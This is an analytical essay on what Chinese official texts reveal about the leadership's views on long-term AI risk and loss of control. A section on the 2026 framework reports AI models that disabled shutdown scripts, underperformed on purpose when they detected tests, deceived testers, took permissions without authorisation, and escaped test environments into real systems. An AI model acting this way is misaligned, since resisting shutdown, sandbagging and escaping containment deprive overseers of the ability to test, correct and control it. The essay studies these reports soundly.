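# What Chinese officials say in public about long-term AI risk, and what outsiders can infer from it

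## How the Party-state forms a view of AI risk, and which parts it publishes

China's AI systems are second only to those of the United States, and its laboratories work under the direction of the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs). Leaders, ministries and advisers have published a good deal about AI since 2017, when Beijing issued a national plan for the technology. A small part of this concerns long-term AI risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from future, more capable systems, including threats to human survival. One such risk is loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

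Foreign governments and researchers read these texts for signs of what the leadership thinks. They want to know whether Chinese leaders would say so if they held a worked-out view of long-term AI risk, and whether outsiders could tell that they held one. No internal assessment of the subject, written for officials and not for publication, has become public. But outsiders know a fair amount about how such assessments circulate on other subjects, because former participants have described the process.

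### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety mostly refers to concerns about what a system might do by itself, while AI security mostly refers to concerns about what an enemy might do to it or with it. *Anquan* covers both and, as Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also covers control of politically sensitive content. China's first AI regulations required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms. These evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights, and did not test whether a model might resist its operators.

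Translation can make policy seem to have changed when it hasn't. In 2018 the leadership called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, which DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, translated as "secure, reliable, and controllable". When Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, used the same words in April 2025, several specialists translated *anquan* as "safe", as an editor's note in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* explains. Someone reading only the English versions might conclude that Beijing's concern had shifted from security to safety. "Controllable" can mislead in a similar way. In 2025 Xi called for chips and software that were "independent and controllable", meaning free of foreign dependence, and Sheehan reads the 2018 slogan in much the same way.

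Some analysts write "safety/security" wherever the Chinese word *anquan* is ambiguous, which is accurate but doesn't tell the reader which meaning was intended. Where the word appears in a document often helps more. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee, the Party's body of some two hundred senior members, called for an AI *anquan* oversight system. The clause appears in a passage on public security governance, near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, while a separate section deals with online content. Sheehan concludes that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Which threats they meant is less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a later article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology". The placement rules out censorship as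 the meaning, but it doesn't establish that anyone was thinking of loss of control.

### The bodies involved

The Politburo, two dozen senior Party figures under Xi, sets the main lines of policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into plans and regulations. Under it, the Ministry of Science and Technology supports research and has an expert committee on AI governance, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the companies. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, wrote the first binding AI rules, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service, and the Foreign Ministry speaks for China at summits and the United Nations. The armed forces answer to the Party through the Central Military Commission, outside the State Council, and have their own research academies.

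Official think tanks do much of the analysis. They include the Central Party School (which trains senior officials), the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (which belongs to the industry ministry).

There is no reason to expect these agencies to share one view. Several are competing to lead AI governance, according to Sheehan, and their different jobs draw their attention to different risks. A regulator focuses on platforms, for example, while an intelligence service looks for foreign interference. The leadership's priorities also change. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership judged China's technology and economy to be. The leadership's view of AI risk may therefore be a temporary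 compromise between agencies, or may not exist in any worked-out form.

### From a memo to a public text

If a professor who advises a ministry became convinced that AI models could evade shutdown within a few years, she could publish an article. But to reach leaders, she would more likely use internal reference (*neican*), the restricted reports that journalists, researchers and officials send upwards.

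Before the professor's memo reaches any official, the professor's superiors have to let it through, and an editor has to select it and cut it to a length that a busy leader will read. Who sees it then depends on the channel. Newspapers, think tanks and universities each have their own, and most of these lead to local and provincial officials. Xinhua, the state news agency, and the People's Daily supply the top leaders directly, according to AP's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*. Fewer people see more highly classified material. According to The China Story, the serial *Neibu cankao* originally went to Central Committee members and the standing committees of provincial Party organisations, while top-secret material goes mainly to Politburo members and provincial Party secretaries.

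A leader who finds an internal report (*neican*) interesting may write a comment on it (*pishi*), which can express approval or give a ministry an order. In *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model*, Tsai (2015) treats this pairing of report and comment as a distinct pattern of policy-making.

Before a comment becomes policy, someone must draft a document. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Howard Wang, 2025) sets out five steps described by Wu Guoguang, who took part in such drafting in the 1980s. Leaders pick a drafting team and give it directions. The team does its research and writes. Leaders and other interested bodies then send comments, and the team revises, often at length. Finally, the responsible body, usually the Politburo, approves the text and officials circulate it. The Party says the 2013 decision on economic reform took 200 days. The report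 to a Party Congress receives several thousand suggestions over about a year.

By then the professor's memo has been cut to a clause, if any of it survives. The debate stays in the internal channel, where officials may disagree because the documents aren't binding. Howard Wang calls the open channel the "heavily polished outer layer" of the system. Outsiders would most like to know which options were rejected, who objected, and how likely anyone thought the danger was, but the polishing removes these details. For example, a call for an oversight system reads the same whether its drafters put the chance of catastrophe at one in three or one in ten thousand.

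A leaked memo would not settle the question either, because it would show only what one author had argued. In Howard Wang's scheme, internal reports have no authority in themselves, and the secret documents that do have authority belong to a separate classified system that published research barely describes.

Deepfake regulation is one case in AI policy where this process can be traced, though it concerns a near-term risk. Face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention and prompted regulators to think about deepfakes. Between 2017 and 2020, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), regulators took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to study the options. A binding rule followed in 2022. The public could see this problem before the state had a policy, but nobody can see a future system escaping control. An assessment of that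 danger would therefore depend far more on what experts choose to write and which channels carry it.

### Six reports that reached the top

Wang Shaoguang, a political scientist at Tsinghua University, collected six cases from 1984 to 1993 in which internal advice succeeded, and published them in a 2014 book. *Formation and functioning of internal reference in six cases* (Yang and Jia, 2023) translates the passage into English.

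Four scientists who had worked on China's nuclear weapons or early satellite programme got the quickest response. On 3 March 1986 they urged the Central Committee to pursue strategic high technology. Deng Xiaoping, then the paramount leader, commented that the matter needed a swift decision. More than 200 experts spent the next six months on a plan, and the leadership approved what became the 863 Program, a state research programme that ran for decades. Two years earlier, 32 scientists had written to propose an Antarctic research station. They asked for 110 million yuan over ten years, when money was short and the station was not expected to bring an early return. At least five senior leaders commented on the letter, and the scientists got less than they had asked for. The station opened on 14 February 1985, a year and a week after they wrote.

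Younger people without such reputations could also reach the leadership if they knew of a channel. Hua Sheng, an economist in his early thirties, took a proposal for two-track pricing from a conference in September 1984 to the secretary-general of the Party's leading group on the economy. By March 1985 the State Council had freed the prices of industrial inputs sold outside the plan. In 1987 Wang Jian, a deputy researcher at the planning commission's institute, sent a report through Xinhua on opening the coast to trade. Deng backed the idea in January 1988, the Politburo approved it on 6 February, and by 18 March the open zones covered 140 cities and counties.

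Cao Siyuan, a staff member at a State Council research centre, had the hardest time. In May 1984 he persuaded a delegate to the national legislature to submit his draft bankruptcy law, and within six months State Council leaders agreed to proceed. Then 41 of 50 speakers in the legislature's standing committee opposed the draft. Cao sent every member his book on the subject and telephoned them one by one, and in December 1986 the law passed with 101 votes for, none against and 9 abstentions. The last case is a 1993 report on the state's fiscal strength, which Wang Shaoguang wrote with one co-author and Xinhua published internally. Leaders adopted six of its seven recommendations.

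So a well-placed outsider can influence the top leadership within months, and eminent scientists can do it faster. Sheehan finds that senior academics still have more say in Chinese policy than company executives do, so this route is presumably open for AI. But the cases are all successes picked by a successful practitioner, and they predate Xi's rule by two decades. The proposals also all gave leaders something to build, open or reform, and none asked them to hold back a technology they wanted, as a serious memo on loss of control might have to.

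### Where reports go wrong

Officials sometimes, but not always, tell the truth through the internal channel. When a new disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the Xinhua reporter Liao Jun assured the public that it did not spread between people, but alerted Beijing to a mysterious and dangerous illness in a confidential report. SCMP's *How China's leaders stay in touch with reality* describes the whole system as a supply of unvarnished truths.

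The AP interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists who were much less sure. They said Xi's consolidation of power had made it risky to question the Party line even in confidence. One Xinhua journalist, known for internal reports that helped bring down a state-company executive, has stopped publishing because it is too risky. Internal reports now draw heavily on online opinion, which censors have already filtered. Bribery is also a problem, though the AP credits Xi with reducing it. Officials in Shanxi province once gave reporters cash and gold ingots to hide a mine accident that had killed 38 people.

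Officials flattered Chinese leaders long before Xi took power. Mao Zedong and Deng both complained that subordinates left out bad news, and Chinese leaders have long sent personal emissaries to check the reports they received, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rosy Reports From Underlings Leave Chinese Leaders in the Dark*.

A public text can be franker than what the internal channel would carry, contrary to the usual assumption. In March 2022 the government adviser Hu Wei published an essay online arguing that Beijing should side with Europe over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Zhao Tong of the Carnegie Endowment, who was familiar with the case, told the AP that Hu doubted his bosses would approve an internal report and hoped that senior officials might notice a public one, even if censors removed it. Censors blocked the essay within hours, after more than 100,000 people had viewed it.

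If the advice leaders receive about AI risk is distorted, it is hard to guess in which direction. An adviser who knows that leaders want to catch up with the United States has a reason to play down a danger that might justify delay, while a scientist whose laboratory depends on safety funding has a reason to play it up. Leaders would read memos from both, and either memo could look sincere.

### Politburo study sessions

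Outsiders come closest to watching leaders learn about AI through collective study sessions, which are lectures for the whole Politburo. A session lasts two hours, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a brief from the East Asian Institute in Singapore. The Party's Central Policy Research Office chooses the topics, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, and preparing a lecture can take months. The brief also finds that Xi has cut the number of scholars who lecture, brought in more officials, and used the sessions to push his own ideas.

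AI has been the announced subject of two Politburo study sessions. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave it on 25 April 2025. In January 2026 Yu Xiaohui of the industry ministry's telecommunications academy lectured on "future industries". The details of the 2025 and 2026 lectures come from the official list, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* ("Collective study of the 20th Central Committee's Politburo"). The list uses the same formula for nearly every lecture: the speaker explained the subject and made suggestions for work, and the members listened carefully and held a discussion. The public can read Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks, but not the suggestions or the discussion.

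Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum on the 2025 session, describes such events as a chance for experts to inform leaders and for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The lecture serves the first purpose and the published version the second. In his published remarks, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and devoted a whole paragraph to safety, which Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, thought unusual for a document of that rank. They also noted that he named no specific technology or scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the remarks did not mention language models or artificial general intelligence, and that the lecturer was a specialist in an older school of computer vision. The participants may have talked frankly about loss of control during the half hour of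 discussion, but there is no evidence that they did.

The Party does not announce every Politburo study session. The official list goes from the 12th, in February 2024, to the 14th, in May. It records the 25th on 28 April 2026, and Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026) reports the 27th, on defence, on 30 July. The Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the Party, says in *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026) that Party media never reported the 26th, which is consistent with the official numbering. The Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform has also held unannounced meetings. Trivium China (2025) noticed that a Party history institute had disclosed that the commission met 29 times between 2017 and 2022, while the public knew of only 27 meetings.

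In both bodies, about one meeting in fourteen went unannounced. This small share would matter little if the missing meetings were random, but Trivium thinks the commission's unannounced meetings probably dealt with sensitive issues, which is the obvious guess. Under this kind of selective publication, the state decides what to publish based on its content, so the published texts are not a fair sample of all texts.

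Ordinary Politburo meetings reveal even less. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Politburo had published no statement in three separate months since October 2022, the same number of months as in nearly five years of Xi's previous term. When a meeting appears in the official record, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局会议*, the entry is usually a line or two long. According to the entry for 30 June 2026, members studied flood control and drought relief. No entry between March 2025 and June 2026 mentions AI.

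### Which texts carry weight

A published text can represent the views of the whole leadership, a single ministry or only its author. Howard Wang ranks Party texts by how much collective approval they have. The table extends his ranking to government and technical documents, ranked by the issuer's standing.

| Kind of text | Whom it speaks for | What it can show about long-term AI risk |
|---|---|---|
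| Central Committee decisions and the general secretary's speeches | The leadership; the decisions after long internal bargaining | That the subject has reached the top, seldom in what form |
| State Council documents | The government, within the Party's line | Which tasks ministries have received |
| Ministry and regulator rules | The issuing body | Which risks the state will actually police |
| Signed essays by ministers | The author, with the weight of the office | How one part of the system wants others to see the issue |
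| Articles in Party journals | The author or, if unsigned, often an institution | Which arguments are acceptable inside the Party |
| Standards-body frameworks | A technical committee | Detailed lists of risks, including remote ones |
| Academic articles | The author alone | What advisers know and may be telling officials |

An authoritative text, one that speaks for the leadership or a named state body, is usually easy to recognise for readers who know the conventions. In the People's Daily, editorials rank highest, followed by articles by "the commentator", and the Central Committee has approved the views in both. Certain pen names belong to official writing teams. An article signed by an individual counts for less, even when the author is important. In 2015 the head of the Party's history research office published an account of Xi's "Chinese Dream" under his own name in the Beijing Daily,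 a city newspaper. Howard Wang treats it only as the opinion of an influential man, which the leadership may well have shared. He adds that these conventions are tendencies. For instance, an article Xi publishes in a journal ranks with his speeches.

The higher a source ranks in authority, the less detail it gives on long-term AI risk. The plenum decision of 2024 gives AI safety one clause. Wagner and Zhou find that standards bodies and national security experts, near the bottom of the table, increasingly mention advanced risks, even existential ones. Academic papers give the most detail. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts avoid contradicting settled policy but have considerable room where the leadership has not made up its mind. A lively public debate among scientists is therefore weak evidence that leaders are worried, and somewhat better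 evidence that they have not yet settled on a policy.

### Set phrases, and the officials who must act on them

Party documents are full of set phrases (*tifa*), officially approved wordings whose appearance, change or disappearance can signal policy. Officials can't skip these phrases, although they sound like padding and foreign readers tend to pass over them. In 2013, for example, the Party announced a change of policy by describing the role of markets in allocating resources as "decisive" instead of "fundamental". A research group on political reform that met in 1986 argued for two days over the single phrase that would sum up its conclusions.

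Howard Wang infers from the Party's published wording that Xi met six years of quiet resistance to putting security on the same level as development. From 2002 the Party's formula made development its top priority. Xi began trying out wordings that ranked the two equally in 2014, but major collective documents in 2015 and 2016 kept development first, and the propaganda outlets did not take up his versions. In 2020 the leadership adopted the phrase "integrated approach to development and security", and its use in Chinese newspapers rose from 40 times in 2019 to 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. Wang acknowledges that nobody could have inferred resistance with confidence in 2014, because the silence became meaningful only after it ended. Anything that top-level texts on AI leave out today is similarly hard to interpret, because the leadership may be arguing about it, may have rejected it, or may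 never have considered it.

Officials show loyalty by repeating a leader's phrase word for word, and a local official told one sociologist that a work report is not good if it leaves out the designated projects. A hundred provincial documents that call for "controllable" AI are therefore little more evidence of the leadership's view than one would be.

Outsiders can learn more when a phrase moves from a lower-ranking document to a higher-ranking one. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Sheehan describes the document as soft law from one ministry. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the idea in nearly the same words. This looks like expert advice reaching the top, but any path from one text to the other is undocumented, and by then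 the idea was common in AI policy everywhere.

This repetition helps the leadership steer a bureaucracy of millions whose members have their own interests, and much of that steering happens in public. Wu Guoguang, who once edited commentary at the People's Daily, called the newspaper a "vehicle of command". MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, argues that the authorities curate information rather than shut it off because they know government and the economy would work badly without it. If leaders published a false account of their priorities to impress foreigners, their own officials would act on it. That is the best reason to take authoritative texts seriously, and it applies most strongly to sentences that assign officials a task, such as Xi's 2025 call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It applies less to the 2023 initiative, which could use more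 expansive language because it sets out principles for international governance.

The constraint does not cover omissions, since officials need no instructions on a subject that leaders prefer to handle in a small circle. It does not rule out vague wording either. The Party can also explain a public phrase in private. In 1983, for example, a restricted teaching journal of the Party school in Xinjiang printed a digest explaining the new set phrases from the previous year's Party Congress. Officials who read "controllable" in a speech on AI may have a similar explanation that foreigners cannot see.

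## What officials have said in public about long-term AI risk

Chinese officials, including Xi himself, have publicly named loss of control as a risk of AI, and their wording has become more direct. In 2024 an official framework said that future loss of control could not be ruled out. By November 2026 a contributor to the Party's leading theoretical journal was writing that some models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. But no known text gives a probability or a date, or states how the leadership ranks this danger against others.

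### From Davos to the Politburo

Diplomats gave some of the plainest early warnings. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and that humans had to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes his remarks. It was compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. MIRI was looking for signs that China would cooperate, so its selection leans towards encouraging statements.

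Ding Xuexiang, a much more senior official, took up the theme at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. Ding, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, said that "reckless competition" between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to work through the United Nations on rules that would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box". In the passage that MIRI quotes, he doesn't say what harm he had in mind. He may have meant an arms race, a wave of cyberattacks or AI that nobody could stop.

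Xi's remarks at the April 2025 Politburo study session carry more authority than Ding's speech. Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks without specifying them. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response much more specific than earlier official calls for an oversight system.

The same contributor noticed that Xi's wording resembled a document from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. The association had circulated the document at the Paris AI summit that February. One goal in the document was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". If Xi's drafters did borrow from it, they kept the idea of early warning but left out the reference to catastrophic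 or existential risks. This is only a guess based on similar wording, though, and early warning is a standard idea in Chinese emergency management.

### Three versions of one framework

Most of the official detail about loss of control comes from a lower-ranking text, the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards, has published a version every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read the framework as an account of what technical experts and policy advisers think.

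The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a standard for judging companies. The Cyberspace Administration, the regulator, guided the 2026 revision, and its data and technology centre helped draft it, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

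China's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework listed loss of control among AI's indirect effects on society, alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use, and students losing creativity by relying on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. According to a paraphrase in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

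Their technical remedies were more ordinary, and included secure software development, better data, evaluation and monitoring, according to the English text reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025). These would help with a faulty product, but it is less clear how they would address a self-aware AI that competes with humans.

A year later the drafters added a trigger to the scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. They also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that they wanted more consensus on tackling the risk together. They also acknowledged that AI could help malicious people build weapons of mass destruction. An expert commentary on the Cyberspace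 Administration's website later explained the new principle as a guard against threats to human survival and development.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control.

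They also list model misbehaviour separately among the technology's inherent flaws, alongside invented answers and hacking by malicious prompts. They write that a model pursuing a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box below the entry cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that performed badly on purpose after detecting a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores.

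The drafters name no companies, but the last case resembles a July 2026 incident, described by The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the controls of a British government test environment.

Escape from human control also remains on the list of indirect risks. The drafters therefore now treat loss of control both as a remote outcome and as an extension of faults that engineers can already observe. This is the biggest change across the three versions. The 2024 scenario included a machine that became self-aware, while the reports cited in 2026 are about models that cheated on tests.

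The proposed remedies have grown less than the warnings. The 2026 document calls for research into shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" and for prompt measures against risks to human survival. But the sentence that mentions catastrophic risks also makes AI innovation and development the first priority.

The Chinese word *shikong* ("loss of control") can refer to a threat to the human species or to an ordinary malfunction, so counting mentions of it also requires checking what it means each time. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say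 over an agent's decisions. An agent that kept deleting files after its user told it to stop would fit this description without threatening human survival.

### Xi at the World AI Conference

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the government published the whole speech in Chinese and English. Before then, foreigners had seen mostly summaries of what he said about AI behind closed doors.

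Xi made four points, the first about openness and innovation and the second about safety. He said countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI and build laws and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he returned to safety, saying that governments had to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing so fast. He also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", evidently a complaint about American export controls.

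Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. At the January study session on future industries, he had raised it as a risk of new technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points to where AI safety appears in the speech. Leaders used to leave it until the end of their remarks or include it in a list, she writes, and Xi had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier.

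Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what their makers intended. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or independence from foreign technology. She thinks an essay published the day before in Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, points to a broad notion of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. But she sees the word "inherent" as a hint that Xi was thinking of flaws in the models themselves as well as their misuse.

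In the speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said that China would help 30 countries adopt a weather-warning system. He was less specific about keeping AI under control, naming no agency, budget, deadline or test that a model would have to pass.

A Xinhua commentary issued the same day follows the safety passage almost word for word, but changes its ending. The commentator replaced Xi's "always under human control" with "safe and controllable" and omitted his later sentence on preventing loss of control. The commentator may simply have been shortening the passage, since "safe and controllable" comes from Xi's own heading for it. Still, someone who read only the commentary would have missed the most striking words in the speech.

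In September, TC260 copied Xi's sentence about monitoring systems and human control into the 2026 framework. Such copying is routine and adds little evidence about what Xi thinks. But the drafters placed the sentence under the principle of preventing loss of control, directly after a line on AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control. So the drafters, at least, read "human control" as concerning what AI systems might do by themselves.

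### Two agencies, two lists

Two security officials published lists of AI risks in the first half of September 2026. On the first of the month Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, named five risks at a press conference. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives them in order:

1. technical weaknesses that engineers cannot fully remove
2. leaps in capability that overturn existing safety methods, with "extreme loss-of-control risk" beginning to show
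3. fast-changing applications
4. misuse
5. technological hegemony

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is far more senior. His signed essay appeared on 13 September in the Cyberspace Administration's own magazine, and he presented it as part of the national security reforms in the new five-year plan, as Caixin reported that evening. Chen's essay also sets out its risks in a numbered order:

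1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds and exploits software flaws at industrial scale. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies mine Chinese data, and Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign products.
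4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear liability outrun the law.
6. **Warfare.** Algorithms are changing how armies gather intelligence, make decisions and find targets.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. The closest is the fifth, in which Chen worries about who is responsible when a system makes decisions automatically. His remedies follow from the headings. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, more research on chips and software, and dedicated AI laws. Rao (2026) notes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that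 Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the same time.

The subject was probably not off limits, since the magazine belongs to the same regulator whose official had listed extreme loss of control twelve days earlier. Chen's list more likely reflects his job running an intelligence service, as most of it concerns foreign adversaries. His ministry had published a similar article in November 2023. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the risks in that article as data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military security.

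Foreign readers can form quite different impressions of Beijing depending on which of these texts they see. MIRI's compilation, updated a month after Chen's essay came out, quotes the framework's warning about recursive self-improvement but doesn't include the essay.

### The Qiushi article of November 2026

The most explicit passage on human survival appeared in an article on the global governance of AI in issue 22 of Qiushi, which went online on 16 November 2026. The journal gives no post or institution for the author, "Qing Yuan", so this may well be a pen name.

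The passage, a single sentence in Chinese, begins, "More alarming still, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints." It then says that AI "may develop goals that are inconsistent with human expectations" during an "intelligence explosion", and that "major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear".

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. The Chinese phrase here, *zhineng baofa*, is a little looser than the English, because *baofa* means an outburst or eruption, while the usual technical term uses *baozha*, "explosion". But the context supports the stronger translation. In the preceding paragraph, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and that conventional assessments can hardly predict the limits of their abilities. The word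 translated as "safety" in the last clause, *anquan*, can also mean "security", but the reference to a threat to human survival leaves little doubt about the scale of the danger.

The sentence on human survival appears deep inside Qing Yuan's article, which describes four obstacles to global governance: the technology keeps changing, its risks cross borders, poor countries are falling behind, and cultures disagree about values. The sentence comes under cross-border risks, after three other dangers. The first is deepfakes, with examples from 2026 of faked recordings of politicians. The second is automated attacks on city water and power systems. The third is military AI, which shortens the time for decisions and could turn an algorithm's error into a wider war. After the sentence, Qing Yuan says that all these risks spread quickly and that no country can handle them alone, then moves on to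 the gap between rich and poor countries.

The article proposes no measures specifically for an intelligence explosion, the gravest danger it describes. Its last part recommends tools for detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes. It also calls for "red lines" that nobody may cross, without specifying any, and repeats Xi's sentence about monitoring systems and human control. Qing Yuan thinks governments should leave industry room to experiment and should not impose a single model of regulation on everyone. Qing Yuan also argues that, since the great powers distrust each other, they should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

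On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the section on the four obstacles as a separate piece, with the sentence on human survival unchanged. The new piece left out the remedies and linked to the original. The editors probably hadn't overlooked the sentence or been embarrassed by it, since they ran it again. But this doesn't show that they wanted to draw attention to it, because they reprinted the whole section, and the new headline mentions only the practical challenges facing global AI governance.

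### A tool without consciousness

The Party's theoretical press had published a calmer view five months earlier. In June 2026 Hongqi Wengao, a sister journal of Qiushi, ran a feature by three scholars on AI and human values. One of them, Yang Jianlei, a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, writes that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own, and is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful "black box".

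Yang describes both the panic about "machines replacing humans" and the blind faith that algorithms can solve everything as a fog of misunderstanding. He warns that these errors, if uncorrected, could well lead to strategic misjudgement. He wants China to concentrate on domestic chips, computing power and industrial uses of AI. He also makes the standard call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

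The two articles conflict less than they first seem to. "Replacing humans" could refer to jobs or to extinction, and Yang doesn't specify which. A system can also be dangerous without being conscious, because it can still pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. Qing Yuan's sentence mentions goals but not consciousness. Yang's criticism applies more to the 2024 framework, which included self-awareness in its scenario.

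They differ on how worried people should be. Yang thinks fear of AI is itself a strategic hazard, while Qing Yuan presents AI's escape from human constraints as a reason for greater alarm. Yang's attitude seems more typical of officials, if CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) is right that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

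Neither article is conclusive evidence of what the leadership thinks. The editors of Hongqi Wengao introduced the feature as a discussion for readers' reference, and Yang writes under his own name and title. Xi's speech came between the two articles, so the range of acceptable opinion may have shifted over the summer, but two articles by different authors are too few to establish that.

### Looking for a probability, a date or a ranking

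The claim that no official text contains an estimate is hard to check. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, a working index, lists 40 official documents from 2017 to October 2026, on subjects from facial recognition to employment. Judging by their titles, none is a forecast or a national assessment of AI risk. But the index omits Xi's speech, Chen's essay and the Qiushi article, so it could also have missed an estimate in a speech or journal. MIRI's compilation is better evidence, because its compilers wanted strong statements and had good reason to quote any official who gave a number or a date, yet they quote none.

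The texts express probability only in words such as "may", "may even" and "cannot rule out", which can mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. The ministry's 2023 article made a slightly stronger claim, that AI was likely to change national security profoundly in the near future, but this forecast concerned threats such as data theft and cyberattacks, not loss of control.

No text gives a date either, but the framework and Qing Yuan now both use "already", about recursive self-improvement and about signs of models escaping constraints. Someone who believes a process has begun probably doesn't expect its end to be centuries away, but neither text discusses when a catastrophe might happen.

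Ranking is where the claim needs the most care, because four passages look something like one:

- **Wang's list** puts extreme loss of control second of five. Nothing in the published summary suggests that the order reflects gravity, and the list seems to run from the technology outwards to its uses and then to world politics.
- **Chen's list** starts with political security. This is the order that doctrine requires, since a government white paper of May 2025 has a heading on keeping political security in first place. Loss of control has no place in the order at all.
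- **The 2026 framework** includes an appendix on grading risks. According to its principles, the grades depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Such a scale helps a regulator decide how strictly to treat a given system. It would not tell anyone whether the leadership fears loss of control more than unemployment or American sanctions.
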